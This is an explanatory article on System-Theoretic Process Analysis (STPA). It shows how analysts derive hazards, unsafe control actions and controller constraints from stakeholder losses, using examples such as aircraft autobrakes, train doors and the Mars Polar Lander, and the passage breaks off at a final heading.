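# Deriving unsafe control actions from losses in System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)

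## What are losses, hazards and control actions?

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method of hazard analysis, which means finding the ways a system could cause harm before it does. Nancy Leveson and John Thomas developed it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and set out the procedure in the *STPA Handbook* (2018). Analysts start with losses, the outcomes that people with a stake in the system will not accept. From these they work out which commands a pilot, a computer or a manager must not give, or must not omit, in particular conditions.

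The rules that people care about most make poor instructions, so analysts derive more specific rules from them. "Cause no deaths" is an outcome-level prohibition, which forbids a result, whatever its cause. A driver, or a computer driving a car, cannot work out from it whether to brake in the next half second. An action-level prohibition forbids an act or an omission in stated conditions, whether or not harm follows. "Never brake" is a crude example that applies in all conditions. Anyone with a log of brake commands could check whether a driver had obeyed it, but a driver who did would soon crash. The analyst wants rules that are as easy to check as "never brake" but still protect life.

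### Safety as a control problem

STPA is based on an accident model, a set of assumptions about how accidents happen, called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). The main statement of STAMP is Leveson's 2012 book *Engineering a Safer World*. In older models, an accident is a chain of events. For example, moisture gets into a tank, the metal corrodes, the weakened tank bursts under pressure, and the fragments injure somebody. An engineer using such a model prevents the accident by breaking a link in the chain, perhaps with thicker metal or a barrier around the tank.

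STAMP includes such chains as a special case, but it attributes losses more broadly to inadequate control, meaning that something should have kept the system within safe limits and did not. On this view, safety is an emergent property. It depends on how the parts interact, so it can't be assessed by examining the parts one at a time. Leveson and Thomas give the example of airspace, where each airline could draw up a sensible timetable and all of them might still try to land at Heathrow at 5 pm. Air traffic control exists to keep the aircraft apart, and inspecting a single aircraft would not show whether the controllers are succeeding.

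The basic unit of the model is a feedback loop. A controller, which may be a person, a program or an organisation, issues control actions (commands) to a process. The controller uses feedback from the process to maintain a process model, which is what it believes about the process and its surroundings. A control algorithm then selects the next command based on those beliefs. For human controllers, engineers usually call the process model a mental model and the control algorithm a set of procedures. For software, "belief" means the stored values on which the next command depends. Because the command depends on the world only through the process model, a controller with a faultless control algorithm can still give a bad command if its model has the car in Park when the car is in Reverse.

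In the workshop slides *STPA Introduction*, Thomas (2024) takes four conditions for control from the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby. A controller needs a goal, a way to affect the process, a way to determine the process's state, and a model of the process. Thomas attributes accidents to violations of these conditions.

Leveson and Thomas use "control" broadly, to include interlocks, maintenance procedures, regulation, insurance, the courts and workplace culture. Analysts can therefore show both a valve and a regulatory agency in one diagram. The breadth also makes STAMP hard to refute, since an investigator can redescribe almost any accident afterwards as a failure of control. A more useful test of STAMP is whether analysts who use it find problems before accidents happen.

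### The Mars Polar Lander

NASA's Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999 and made no contact after its descent. *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), by the Special Review Board that the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) appointed as manager of the mission, gives premature shutdown of the descent engines as the probable cause. The spacecraft sent no data during the descent, so the Board reconstructed events from ground tests. It had little doubt about this explanation but could not rule out others.

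The lander had to cut its engines within 50 milliseconds of touching the ground or it might overturn. A magnetic sensor in each of its three legs signalled contact. The legs unfolded at an altitude of about 1,500 metres, while the craft still hung from its parachute, and the jolt typically made the sensors give a brief false signal. The software read each sensor 100 times a second and treated two positive readings in a row as a touchdown. According to the JPL Special Review Board, a false signal of 20 milliseconds or more would always produce two such readings, and most of the leg tests produced signals long enough to register as a touchdown.

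The software stored that result and did not clear it. At 40 metres it checked for faulty sensors and then began to act on touchdown data. The jolt was over by then, so each sensor correctly read "no contact" and passed the check. The stored value still indicated a landing, so the software shut down the engines. The lander was then descending at about 13 metres per second and would have hit the surface at about 22, instead of the planned 2.4.

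Thomas draws the sequence as one control loop. The feedback was a touchdown signal received in the air, the process model showed the spacecraft on the ground, and the control action was a command to disable the thrusters. Thomas adds on the slide, "No single component failed!" This is fair enough for the sensors and engines, because engineers already knew that the sensors gave a false signal when the legs unfolded, and the engines did as commanded.

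It is harder to say whether the software failed. Mission engineers had written a system-level requirement that the software should not use touchdown data until the last 12 metres of the descent (later 40), but the software specification omitted it. The Board says that the software "was not properly implemented". Leveson, in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, places more emphasis on the requirements, which never described the false signals, so the designers did not allow for them. Thomas's claim holds if "failed" means "departed from its own written specification", but not if it means "departed from what the system's engineers had asked for". The first sense is the relevant one for STAMP, because every part of this lander could have passed a test against its own specification.

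Shutting down the engines at 40 metres destroys the lander, but the same command would have been right a few seconds later, because the lander may tip over if its engines keep running on the ground. A rule about the engine command can therefore be correct only if it specifies the conditions. Leveson and Thomas describe a 2012 accident in Moscow with the opposite error. A Tupolev airliner touched down so softly in a crosswind that its weight-on-wheels switches did not register the landing. The software that prevents pilots from deploying the thrust reversers in flight therefore blocked them. The pilots expected the reversers to deploy as usual and applied high engine power to stop sooner, which drove the aircraft forward until it hit a highway embankment.

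Long before STPA, engineers used fault trees and failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) to find dangers. A fault tree starts from an unwanted event and works down, through AND and OR gates, to the combinations of failures that would produce it. FMEA starts with the ways each component can fail and traces the consequences upwards. Both suit hardware that wears out at random, where an engineer can put a probability on each failure. Software does not wear out, so all its errors are design errors, and Leveson considers both techniques weak against those. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, extends this criticism to most of the older tools, whose assumptions about the causes of accidents she considers no longer complete. The Mars Polar Lander is slightly awkward evidence for this, because JPL's experts had included a premature touchdown signal in a fault tree before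 the landing. They dropped the matter after the contractor, Lockheed Martin Astronautics, described the software's design and testing to them. The tree included the right event, but the experts still lacked an account of how working parts could cause it.

### From losses to hazards

A loss is harm to something that stakeholders value. Besides death and injury, the *Handbook* lists damage to a vehicle, pollution, a failed mission, leaked information and dissatisfied customers. To draw up the list, an analyst identifies the stakeholders, asks what each values, and restates each value as a loss. For example, a power company values generating electricity, so one loss is the loss of generation. Losses should not mention components or causes such as "human error". If the stakeholders decide to exclude a loss, the analyst should record that decision. Every later result traces back to a loss on this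 list, so analysts can rank their findings by the seriousness of those losses, but the analysis does not directly address harms that nobody thought to list.

Many losses depend on things that no engineer controls. The *Handbook* gives the example of a nuclear power station, where deaths after an accident may depend on the release of radioactive material, the distance to the nearest city and the wind direction. The designers can control the release, but not the wind and perhaps not the city's location. The release is therefore the hazard, and the wind and the city are part of the environment.

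The *Handbook* defines a hazard as a system state or set of conditions that will lead to a loss when combined with a particular set of worst-case environmental conditions. Applying this definition requires deciding where the system ends. Leveson and Thomas advise drawing the boundary around the parts over which the designers have some control. The analyst chooses the boundary, which need not be physical. The Eclipse Trustable Software Framework's *RAFIA STPA glossary*, which adapts STPA for software projects, calls it an arbitrary construct that may only mark a division of responsibility. The choice needs care in software because code seldom harms anyone until it runs inside something else. An analyst who draws the boundary tightly around one component of a car may be unable to see how that component's unsafe behaviour could injure a passenger.

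Because the definition refers to "worst-case" conditions, a system state counts as a hazard if some conditions would turn it into a loss, however unlikely they are. A chemical plant that leaks toxic gas is in a hazardous state even if the wind carries the gas out to sea and nobody is hurt, because a different wind could lead to a loss. The leak remains a hazard even if earlier leaks caused no losses.

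### Writing a hazard down

Leveson and Thomas give a template for hazards with three parts: the system, the unsafe condition, and a link to the losses that could follow. An analyst then inverts the condition to get a system-level constraint, something that the whole system must satisfy. Their first aviation example looks like this:

| | System | Condition | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Aircraft | violate minimum separation standards in flight | Loss of life, aircraft, mission or customer satisfaction |
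| System-level constraint | Aircraft | must satisfy minimum separation standards from other aircraft and objects | The hazard above |

Some constraints instead specify what must happen if the hazard occurs anyway. If aircraft do come too close, for example, something must detect the violation and prevent a collision. The constraint does not require the aircraft to carry a collision-avoidance system, because naming a solution so early could lead analysts to overlook a better one.

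A well-formed hazard must describe a state of the whole system, not of a component or the environment. That state must lead to a loss in some worst-case environment, and it must be one that the designers want the system never to enter.

"Aircraft in flight" passes the first two tests because it is a state of the system and could arguably lead to a crash in bad enough conditions. It fails the third because aircraft are meant to fly, and inverting it would produce a constraint that keeps every aircraft on the ground. Without the third test, the worst-case definition would count almost everything a useful machine does as a hazard.

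"Brake failure" fails the first test because it names a component and a possible cause. A hazard should name the dangerous state that the cause could lead to, such as an aircraft leaving the runway. This distinction affects what the analyst finds. In one case from the *Handbook*, an airliner landed on a very wet runway and its wheels skimmed over the water. The software did not register a landing and blocked the thrust reversers, and the aircraft ran off the end. The hazard "aircraft leaves the runway" covers this accident as well as a broken brake, but an analyst who began from "brake failure" would have had little reason to look for it.

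The *Handbook* advises against using words like "unsafe" in a hazard, as in "aircraft experiences unsafe flight", because the hazard is supposed to define what "unsafe" means. It adds that a list of more than about seven to ten hazards is usually too detailed, and that the analyst should merge some and split them again later if needed.

### The control structure and the four steps

Even a well-written constraint does not specify which commands to give. For example, "Aircraft must satisfy minimum separation standards" applies to everyone in the airspace but does not determine what any one pilot or air traffic controller should do next. To work that out, the analyst needs to know who can give which commands to whom.

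A control structure is a diagram of controllers, the processes they control, the control actions running down and the feedback running up, with greater authority higher on the page. A box can be both a controller and a controlled process. An aircraft's automation, for example, takes commands from the crew and gives commands to the physical systems below it. The arrows represent information that can pass between boxes, and they need not match any wiring. An arrow from air traffic control to a flight crew means that air traffic controllers can send instructions, but not that the instructions will be correct, arrive in time, be obeyed or have any effect. Sometimes the diagram alone reveals a flaw, such as a controller that can issue a command but gets no feedback for judging when it is safe.

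STPA puts these pieces together in four steps:

1. Define the purpose of the analysis: the losses, the system boundary, the hazards and the system-level constraints.
2. Model the control structure.
3. Identify the unsafe control actions, which are commands that lead to a hazard when a controller gives or withholds them in a particular context.
4. Identify loss scenarios, which explain why a controller would act unsafely, or how a hazard could arise although the controller gave the right command.

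Only the first step, in which the analyst lists losses and hazards, depends on the kind of loss. The later steps are the same for a leak of private data as for a plane crash. Analysts who discover a new hazard in the third or fourth step go back and add it to the list.

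## How does an analyst get from a loss to a forbidden action?

A control structure shows which commands exist and who can give them, but not when a command is dangerous. To find that out, the analyst connects each command to the hazards. Leveson and Thomas demonstrate the procedure on an airliner's wheel brakes. ARP 4761, a guideline on aircraft safety assessment from the engineering society SAE, already included a worked example of a wheel-brake system using older techniques. *A Comparison of SAE ARP 4761 and STPA Safety Assessment Processes* (Fleming, Thomas and Leveson, 2015) applies STPA to the same system.

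The guideline's requirements for the brakes are probabilities. One limits unnoticed, unintended braking of a single wheel during takeoff to fewer than five occurrences in a billion flights. A programmer cannot write such a figure into the software that commands the brakes. STPA instead leads to requirements such as "the brake computer must not command braking during a normal takeoff".

An airliner on the ground slows down with its wheel brakes, reverse thrust from the engines, and spoilers, which are panels that rise from the wings. The pilots can apply the wheel brakes with pedals. They can also arm Autobrake before landing to apply the brakes automatically after touchdown. Autobrake is part of a computer called the Brake System Control Unit (BSCU).

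### From loss of life to a limit on deceleration

The chain starts with a loss that the stakeholders identify, L-1 (loss of life or injury). The engineers then identify a hazard that could lead to it, H-4 ("Aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground"). They also link H-4 to two other losses, because it could damage the aircraft or upset the airline's customers.

H-4 is still too general to link to a particular command. To narrow it, Leveson and Thomas ask what somebody would have to control to prevent it. For an aircraft on the ground, these are deceleration, acceleration and steering. The analyst then lists how poor control of each could bring the aircraft too close to something. This gives ten sub-hazards, three of them about deceleration, and the analyst turns each into a constraint on the process. Analysts on small projects can skip this refinement.

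| Sub-hazard | Process constraint |
|---|---|
| H-4.1: The aircraft slows down too little after landing, in a rejected takeoff or while taxiing | SC-6.1: Deceleration must begin within TBD seconds of a landing or rejected takeoff and reach at least TBD m/s² |
| H-4.2: Uneven deceleration turns the aircraft towards other objects | SC-6.2: Uneven deceleration must not cause loss of directional control or take the aircraft off the runway, taxiway or apron |
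| H-4.3: The aircraft decelerates after V1 during takeoff | SC-6.3: Nothing may decelerate the aircraft after V1 during takeoff |

A rejected takeoff is one that the crew abandon while still on the runway. V1 is the point in the takeoff run beyond which stopping is more dangerous than continuing. V1 appears in neither L-1 nor H-4, so the analyst cannot deduce SC-6.3 from them by logic alone. Somebody who knows how aircraft take off has to supply V1.

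"TBD" stands for "to be determined". The analysis establishes that there must be a minimum rate of deceleration, but engineers have to work out the rate for the particular aircraft and the runways it will use.

Even SC-6.3 is a simplification. Leveson and Thomas acknowledge that in very rare circumstances a pilot is safer braking after V1, but leave those cases out to keep the example short. A later version of the constraint in the *Handbook* forbids deceleration after V1 only "absent direct pilot action". Without that exception, a designer who took the rule literally might build a computer that overrides a pilot with a good reason to stop.

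### Dividing up the work

The process constraints apply to the aircraft as a whole, so the analyst adds detail to the control structure to find out which controllers are responsible for meeting them. The flight crew are at the top, the BSCU is below them and the physical brakes are at the bottom. Inside the BSCU, an Autobrake controller determines when to brake automatically and a hydraulic controller operates the valves.

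System engineers then assign each part of the system the responsibilities needed to satisfy the constraints together. The crew decide when to brake and whether to brake by hand or through Autobrake. They also set up the BSCU beforehand, monitor it, and take over if it malfunctions. The BSCU applies the brakes when the crew command it, pulses them during a skid, and brakes automatically after a landing or a rejected takeoff. The physical brakes slow the wheels on command. The engineers label each responsibility with the number of the constraint it helps satisfy, such as SC-6.1 for automatic braking.

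These assignments are design decisions. SC-6.1 does not require an automatic brake, and another team could leave all braking to the pilots. The forbidden actions would then differ, because they depend on which controller can give each command as well as on the hazard.

The responsibilities determine which commands and feedback the design needs. A crew that must be able to take over from a faulty BSCU needs a way to switch it off, and a BSCU that must brake automatically after landing needs a Brake command. The BSCU also needs a process model that includes whether the aircraft has landed, and signals that keep that model accurate. Those signals might come from switches that detect weight on the wheels, the kind that failed to detect the soft landing in Moscow.

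The analysis can continue before the diagram is finished. Leveson and Thomas require only one controller, one control action and one controlled process to begin, and they expect the later steps to expose missing commands and feedback. Engineers can therefore start before they have chosen any hardware, when changing the design is still cheap.

### Four ways a command can be unsafe

For each command, the analyst now asks whether a hazard could result from withholding it, from giving it, from giving it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or from continuing it too long or stopping it too soon.

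Leveson and Thomas answer these questions for Autobrake's Brake command with six unsafe control actions (UCAs). The right-hand column below gives the controller constraint that follows from each. The "landing roll" is the aircraft's run along the runway after touchdown.

| Type | Unsafe control action | Sub-hazards | Controller constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld | UCA-1: Autobrake does not command braking in the landing roll when the BSCU is armed | H-4.1 | C-1: It must command braking in those conditions |
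| Given | UCA-2: Autobrake commands braking during a normal takeoff | H-4.3, H-4.6 | C-2: It must not command braking during a normal takeoff |
| Given, but too weak | UCA-5: Autobrake commands too little braking in the landing roll | H-4.1 | C-5: It must not command less than a TBD level of braking in the landing roll |
| Given, but uneven | UCA-6: Autobrake commands more braking on one side in the landing roll | H-4.1, H-4.2 | C-6: It must not command uneven braking in the landing roll |
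| Mistimed | UCA-3: Autobrake commands braking more than TBD seconds after touchdown | H-4.1 | C-3: It must command braking within TBD seconds of touchdown |
| Wrong duration | UCA-4: Autobrake stops braking in the landing roll before the aircraft has slowed to a TBD taxi speed | H-4.1 | C-4: It must not stop braking before the aircraft reaches that speed |

The entry for withholding the command keeps a designer from treating a system that does nothing as safe. A computer that never braked would satisfy C-2, but it would violate C-1 on landing, and the aircraft might run off the runway.

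Giving the command can be unsafe in several ways. Any braking is wrong during a normal takeoff. Braking is right in the landing roll, but the BSCU also specifies how hard to brake, so it can command too little or too much. It can also brake one side harder than the other and turn the aircraft. Analysts therefore check size and direction for every command that has them. The six UCAs do not include excessive braking, but Leveson and Thomas add it in a longer table, where they also note that a crew who press the pedals too hard can burst a tyre or injure passengers. Thomas also lists needless repetition as a way a command can be unsafe.

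A control action can be unsafe because it comes too early or too late. UCA-3 concerns late braking, but braking before touchdown is also dangerous, because a locked wheel can burst its tyre when it meets the runway. Similarly, astronauts on the International Space Station have to capture an unmanned cargo craft, but they must not give the capture command before the craft is deactivated.

Questions about duration apply only to a command that continues over time. Autobrake could start braking promptly after touchdown and then release the brakes a second later, which would satisfy C-3 but violate C-4. It could also brake for too long and leave the aircraft stationary on the runway. If the designers replaced the continuous Brake command with two commands, Start Braking and Stop Braking, neither would have a duration. The analyst would then record the early release as a Stop Braking command that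 came too soon. Because the danger is the same under either category, it matters little which column of a table the analyst uses, as long as the problem appears somewhere.

Thomas illustrates the four types with a diagram that has time along the bottom and a safe command in the middle. A command that starts slightly early is still safe. Commands that start too early or too late, stop too soon or last too long, or are too strong or too weak lie further out on each side. The UCAs mark out the whole boundary of safe behaviour only if the analyst has found them all. Leveson and Thomas call the four categories "provably complete", but the analyst still has to work out which UCAs belong in each.

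For that knowledge, Leveson and Thomas recommend a small team with experts in areas such as software, operations and maintenance, led by a facilitator who knows STPA. They warn that the system's designers can be poor contributors at this stage. Some see the exercise as an attack on their work, or argue for removing a UCA from the list because they have already dealt with it or assumed it was impossible. Testers are often better contributors because their job is to question specifications.

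### The five parts of an unsafe control action

An analyst writes every unsafe control action (UCA) in the same form, with a source, a type, a control action, a context and a link to hazards. *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice* (Thomas, Klein and Holthaus, 2026) uses the form as a fill-in template for a quite different system. The controller there is a site reliability engineer, who keeps a large online service running and can respond to a fault by rolling the software back to its previous version.

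| Part | Wheel brakes | Online service |
|---|---|---|
| Source | BSCU Autobrake | Site reliability engineer |
| Type | provides | provides |
| Control action | Brake command | Rollback to the previous version |
| Context | during a normal takeoff | when the previous version has a security issue |
| Link to hazards | The aircraft decelerates after V1, or accelerates too little | The service delivers data to unauthorised parties |

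The source determines which controller the eventual rule will apply to. The control action must appear in the control structure, so an analyst who wants to write about a command missing from the diagram must first add it. The parts can go in any order. JASA's *UCA(Unsafe Control Action)の識別のコツ* (2025), a Japanese industry association's guide to identifying UCAs, puts the context first in the same brake example because that reads more naturally in Japanese.

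Most of the analyst's work is specifying the context. Braking, like the engine shutdown on the Mars Polar Lander, is right at some moments and wrong at others. If a command were unsafe in every context, engineers would leave it out of the design. The context can include the state of the process, the environment, earlier commands or the state of the controller itself. UCA-1 uses two of these, because it applies only when the aircraft is in its landing roll and the BSCU is armed.

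The link shows why the UCA matters. If an analyst finds a clearly bad action that leads to none of the listed hazards, a hazard may be missing. Thomas and colleagues give the example of an engineer rolling back a version that is causing customers no trouble. None of their four hazards covers this action, so they add a fifth, that the service cannot keep to its release schedule, and trace it to loss of legal compliance. They do not explain why they chose that loss, and lost revenue seems a more obvious consequence.

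Links between unsafe control actions and hazards are easy to get wrong, even for experts. Leveson and Thomas link UCA-2 to H-4.3 and H-4.6 in one table, to H-4.3 and H-4.5 in their explanation of UCA-2 and beside constraint C-2, and only to H-4.3 in the diagram of the five parts. Their explanation describes H-4.5 as insufficient acceleration during takeoff, but their list of sub-hazards gives that as H-4.6, so H-4.6 is the correct link. H-4.5 in the list is uneven acceleration that turns the aircraft towards other objects. The mistake does not alter C-2, but in a real project, an engineer who changed the requirements for takeoff acceleration and searched for everything linked to H-4.6 could miss UCA-2 if it were linked to H-4.5 instead.

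### The context must be a present condition

Beginners often describe a command's result and leave out the circumstances in which the controller gives the command. Leveson and Thomas give "BSCU Autobrake provides Brake command resulting in a collision" as an incorrect example. The correct version replaces "resulting in a collision" with "during normal takeoff".

Inverting the incorrect version gives the rule that Autobrake must not give a Brake command that results in a collision. This again prohibits an outcome and only adds the controller's name. When the BSCU has to decide whether to brake, the collision has not happened, so no sensor can report it. But the BSCU can receive signals that distinguish a takeoff from a landing, so a programmer can implement a rule that refers to takeoff.

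The two versions also classify events differently. Suppose Autobrake applies the brakes early in a takeoff, and the pilots notice at once, switch off the BSCU and stop safely. The incorrect version is not violated, because there was no collision. But the braking does violate C-2, so the airline can investigate it before the same fault occurs close to V1 on a short runway.

Analysts can still record the result of an action, for readers who do not know why it is dangerous, as long as they also give the context. The longer tables in the *Handbook* often include such notes. One entry lists the crew braking before touchdown, with a note in brackets that this can lock the wheels or burst a tyre.

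### The context must be the true state

The context must also describe the actual state of the world, not the controller's belief about it. Leveson and Thomas therefore reject "Autobrake provides Brake command when it incorrectly believes the aircraft is landing". The false belief is one possible cause of UCA-2. A UCA that mentions only this belief would miss other causes, such as a programming error that makes Autobrake brake during takeoff even though its process model correctly shows a takeoff.

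It would also produce a useless rule. No controller can obey "do not brake when you wrongly believe that you are landing", because a controller that knew its belief was wrong would no longer hold it.

The next step of STPA, finding the causes of each UCA, also depends on this rule. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, begins by taking the UCA's context as true and asking what the controller's inputs showed at the time. For the Mars Polar Lander, the UCA is that the thruster controller commands the engines to shut down when the lander is in the air. If the touchdown signal correctly showed that the lander was in the air and the controller shut down the engines anyway, the analyst examines the controller's software, its stored beliefs and its other inputs. If the signal did not show that the lander was in the air, the analyst looks for the reason in the sensors and the physics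 of the legs. An analyst who had written "when the controller believes that it has landed" would already have assumed part of the cause.

A BSCU that does not apply the brakes because its weight switches failed to detect the landing still violates C-1. The constraint describes the behaviour that safety requires, and the designers have to provide feedback good enough to make that behaviour possible.

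### From an unsafe action to a rule

Once the UCA is well written, the analyst inverts it. "Autobrake provides" becomes "Autobrake must not provide", and "does not provide" becomes "must provide". The context stays the same. Thomas gives a template for each type of UCA: the controller must give the command in certain conditions, must not give it in others, must give it within a certain time of some event, or must stop giving it within a certain time of some event. The last template covers commands that last too long. For a command that stops too soon, the analyst needs a constraint against stopping early. Under C-4, for example, Autobrake must not release the brakes before the aircraft has slowed to taxi speed.

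Each constraint now applies to one controller and one command. An inspector with records of the BSCU's commands and the aircraft's movements could check whether Autobrake complied with C-2 on any given flight, without waiting for an accident.

The inspector would first need to know what "a normal takeoff" covers. The word "normal" excludes rejected takeoffs, in which Autobrake is supposed to brake, but it is less clear when a takeoff ends. The wheels are still spinning after the aircraft leaves the ground, and Leveson and Thomas require the brakes to stop them before the landing gear retracts. If "takeoff" includes the first moments of the climb, C-2 forbids a braking command that another constraint requires. Their longer table avoids this conflict with a more exact context, in which Autobrake brakes before the wheels have left the ground and nobody has rejected the takeoff. An engineer would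 need this version to program C-2.

### Commands that people give

The procedure is the same when the controller is a person. Leveson and Thomas apply it to the crew's Power Off command, which disables the BSCU and makes an alternative braking mode available.

Withholding the Power Off command is unsafe when the wheel-brake system is behaving abnormally, because the crew need the alternative mode. Giving it is unsafe when the system is working normally and the aircraft needs the anti-skid function. The crew give it too early if they switch off the BSCU before Autobrake or the anti-skid function has finished its work. Power Off has no duration, so the analyst marks the duration column "not applicable". If the BSCU stays off for too long, the analyst records this under the Power On command, as withheld or given too late.

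A constraint on software becomes a requirement for programmers. For a human operator, Thomas uses the same four templates but turns the constraint into a procedure. The site reliability engineers in the 2026 workshop are also human controllers, and one of the unsafe control actions that Thomas and colleagues write for them is failing to roll back when the current version is harming customers. A team could invert this into a rule that engineers must roll back in that situation, and put the rule in its instructions for on-call staff.

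Mistakes in inverting a UCA into a constraint can leave people with instructions they cannot follow. Leveson and Thomas list the constraint "The crew must not power off the BSCU during autobraking", yet the crew must also power it off when the brakes behave abnormally. If that happens during autobraking, the crew cannot obey both rules. The UCA behind the first rule does not create this conflict, because it applies only when the wheel-brake system is functioning normally. Leveson and Thomas dropped that condition when they turned the UCA into a constraint, and restoring it removes the conflict.

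## How much of the derivation can be written formally and computed?

A program can find the conflict between the two rules about Power Off if analysts write the rules in a form it can compare. *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (Thomas, 2012) introduced such a form, and Thomas's 2013 doctoral thesis of the same title developed it. Until then, analysts had worked through the four types of unsafe control action without a fixed procedure for finding contexts. Using this form, software can list the possible contexts, merge similar ones, generate rules and detect contradictions. It can determine which contexts are dangerous only if engineers also give it a model of how the system behaves.

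### An unsafe control action in symbols

Thomas writes an unsafe control action as a tuple (S, T, CA, C), where S is the source controller, T the type, CA the control action and C the context. For example, if a train's door controller opens the doors while the train is moving, S is the door controller, T is "Provided", CA is the open-doors command and C is "the train is moving".

A tuple counts as an unsafe control action only if it has nine properties:

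| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | S is one of the system's controllers |
| 2 | T is either "Provided" or "Not Provided" |
| 3 | CA is a command that S can give |
| 4 | C is one of the possible contexts for S |
| 5 | Every variable in the context is relevant to the hazards |
| 6 | Every value is one that its variable can take |
| 7 | Each condition pairs one variable with one value, such as "train motion: stopped" |
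| 8 | The context combines such conditions, and no two of them concern the same variable |
| 9 | The action or omission can cause at least one of the listed hazards |

A program can check properties 1 to 8 using only the control structure and a list of variables with their values. Property 9 corresponds to the link to hazards in the written form, and it is the only property that depends on what happens in the physical world.

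Thomas originally required an unsafe control action to cause a hazard, but Thomas's thesis requires only that it be able to cause one. The looser wording suits a worst-case method better. For example, closing a nuclear reactor's main steam valve while the pressure is high may or may not force a relief valve open, and an analyst would want to list it either way.

### Where the variables come from

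The variables come from the wording of the hazards. For the train doors, Thomas gets four of them from three hazards:

| Hazard | Variable | Values |
|---|---|---|
| H-1: Doors close on a person in the doorway | Doorway | Person in it / clear |
| H-2: Doors open when the train is moving or not at a platform | Train motion | Moving / stopped |
| | Train position | At a platform / not at a platform |
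| H-3: People cannot get out during an emergency | Emergency | Yes / no |

A variable needs only the values that make a difference to a hazard. A train's speed varies continuously, but for opening the doors it matters only whether the speed is zero. "Emergency" covers fire, smoke and toxic gas, because Thomas defines it as any condition that requires evacuation. The values must still cover every possibility. For example, "open" and "closed" are not enough for a door, because it can also be partly open.

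The controller's process model must include at least the variables in the unsafe contexts, so an engineer can check an existing design by comparing those variables with the information the controller receives.

Hazards describe the whole system, and a controller deep inside a machine may deal with quantities that no hazard mentions. To connect the two, Thomas uses a process model hierarchy, which breaks each variable down into the variables that determine it. The example is a simplified proton therapy machine, which treats tumours by aiming a beam of protons at part of a patient's body. The hazard is that the machine irradiates a prohibited area. This gives two variables: the area that the machine is about to irradiate and the areas that it must not. A radiation oncologist specifies the prohibited areas, so Thomas breaks down only the irradiated area:

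- Patient position
  - Position of the table
  - Position of the patient on the table
- Beam target
  - Energy, shape and trajectory of the beam
- Beam dose
  - Intensity of the beam
  - Time at the target

Motors move the table, and a body cast or bite mould holds the patient still on it. The motor controller has a variable for the table's position but none for the irradiated area. An analyst can therefore write an unsafe control action at the controller's level, such as failing to stop a motor when the table reaches a certain part of the machine. The hierarchy connects that omission to the hazard. If engineers later replace the body cast, they can look up which unsafe control actions depend on the patient's position on the table instead of repeating the whole analysis.

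### Listing the contexts for one command

A context table lists the combinations of values for a single command. For opening the train doors, Thomas uses motion, emergency and position. Three variables with two values each give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 contexts, which reduce to four rows:

| Train motion | Emergency | Train position | Contexts covered | Is opening the doors hazardous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
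| Moving | Either | Either | 4 | Yes |
| Stopped | Yes | Either | 2 | No |
| Stopped | No | Not at a platform | 1 | Yes |
| Stopped | No | At a platform | 1 | No |

Contexts merge when a variable doesn't affect the answer. For example, people need to get out of a train that has stopped in an emergency, wherever it is.

Withholding the command needs its own table, which includes the state of the doorway because doors that fail to reopen can trap a person. Four two-valued variables give 16 contexts, which Thomas merges into five rows. Withholding the command is hazardous in two rows, one where the train has stopped in an emergency and one where it has stopped at a platform with a person in the doorway. Keeping the doors shut at an ordinary stop inconveniences passengers but leads to none of the three hazards, so the answer in that row is "no". The answer would change if the stakeholders counted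 inconvenience as a loss.

The number of contexts is the product of the number of values each variable can take, so it doubles with each extra two-valued variable. In the slides *Generating Executable Software Requirements through Hazard Analysis*, Thomas adds the door's position (open, closed or partly open) as a fifth variable and gives every variable the extra value "unknown", for cases where the controller lacks information. This raises the number of contexts from 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 48 without "unknown" to 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 324. The controller can give or withhold each of four commands (open, stop opening, close and stop closing), which makes 324 × 4 × 2 = 2,592 candidates for a single door controller.

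A train is always either moving or stationary, so the value "unknown" can only describe what the controller knows. Including it therefore departs from the rule that a context describes the true state of the world. But a programmer has to specify what the doors do when a speed sensor stops reporting, and a table without "unknown" doesn't cover that case.

Analysts don't have to fill in large tables row by row. They can write general rules and let a program apply them. Thomas does this for the reactor's main steam valve, which operators close to isolate a steam generator after a leak. Three possible leaks and the state of the backup cooling give 16 contexts, and three rules are enough to fill the table for leaving the valve open:

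- If nothing leaks, leaving it open is safe.
- If a tube in the steam generator has ruptured, leaving it open can cause all four of the plant's hazards.
- If only the steam line or the feedwater pipe leaks, leaving it open can overheat the reactor or push equipment beyond its limits.

Thomas reports using a few such rules to fill tables with hundreds of rows. The program can also find contexts that no rule covers or where rules conflict.

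Engineers can also save work by judging a small table and having software expand it. A real door controller has to infer from sensor readings whether the train is moving, so Thomas replaces the four variables with ten more detailed ones, including the readings of three speed sensors. With two values each, these would give 1,024 contexts, too many for anyone to review. The engineer instead specifies how the detailed variables determine each original one, and a program substitutes these definitions into the small table and simplifies the result.

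The expanded table can be wrong if a sensor reading is wrong. In one row, two speed sensors read "stopped", the third reads "moving" and another sensor detects toxic gas. The row classifies keeping the doors closed as not hazardous, because the example treats the single "moving" reading as evidence that the train is moving. If the third sensor is faulty and the train is stopped, the controller leaves the passengers shut in with the gas. Analysts have to catch such cases in the fourth step of STPA.

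### Engineers still judge what is dangerous

A program can generate all 2,592 candidates from properties 1 to 8, but engineers have to apply property 9 by filling in the last column of the table. Thomas calls this "a trimming exercise". The generated list contains all the real unsafe control actions, so engineers only have to remove the harmless candidates.

That is true only for the variables on the list. The door tables have no variable for which side of the train the platform is on, so they can't include the command that opens the doors on the wrong side. Thomas acknowledges that the procedure relies on the analyst to identify the relevant variables and values. The defence is that every method does, and that an analyst who identifies them explicitly is less likely to miss something. This seems right, since anyone who sees "at a platform" listed as a variable can ask which side the platform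 is on.

The trimming can be difficult too. Suppose the doors have closed on somebody and the train is stopped between stations. Opening them would free the person, who might then fall onto the track. In the thesis, Thomas marks keeping the doors closed as not hazardous, assuming that a crew member will come to help. In the slides, Thomas marks withholding the open command as hazardous whenever the train is stopped and the doors are closing on an obstruction, wherever the train is. A longer table would not settle which answer is right, because that depends on whether help will come.

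### Timing with only two types

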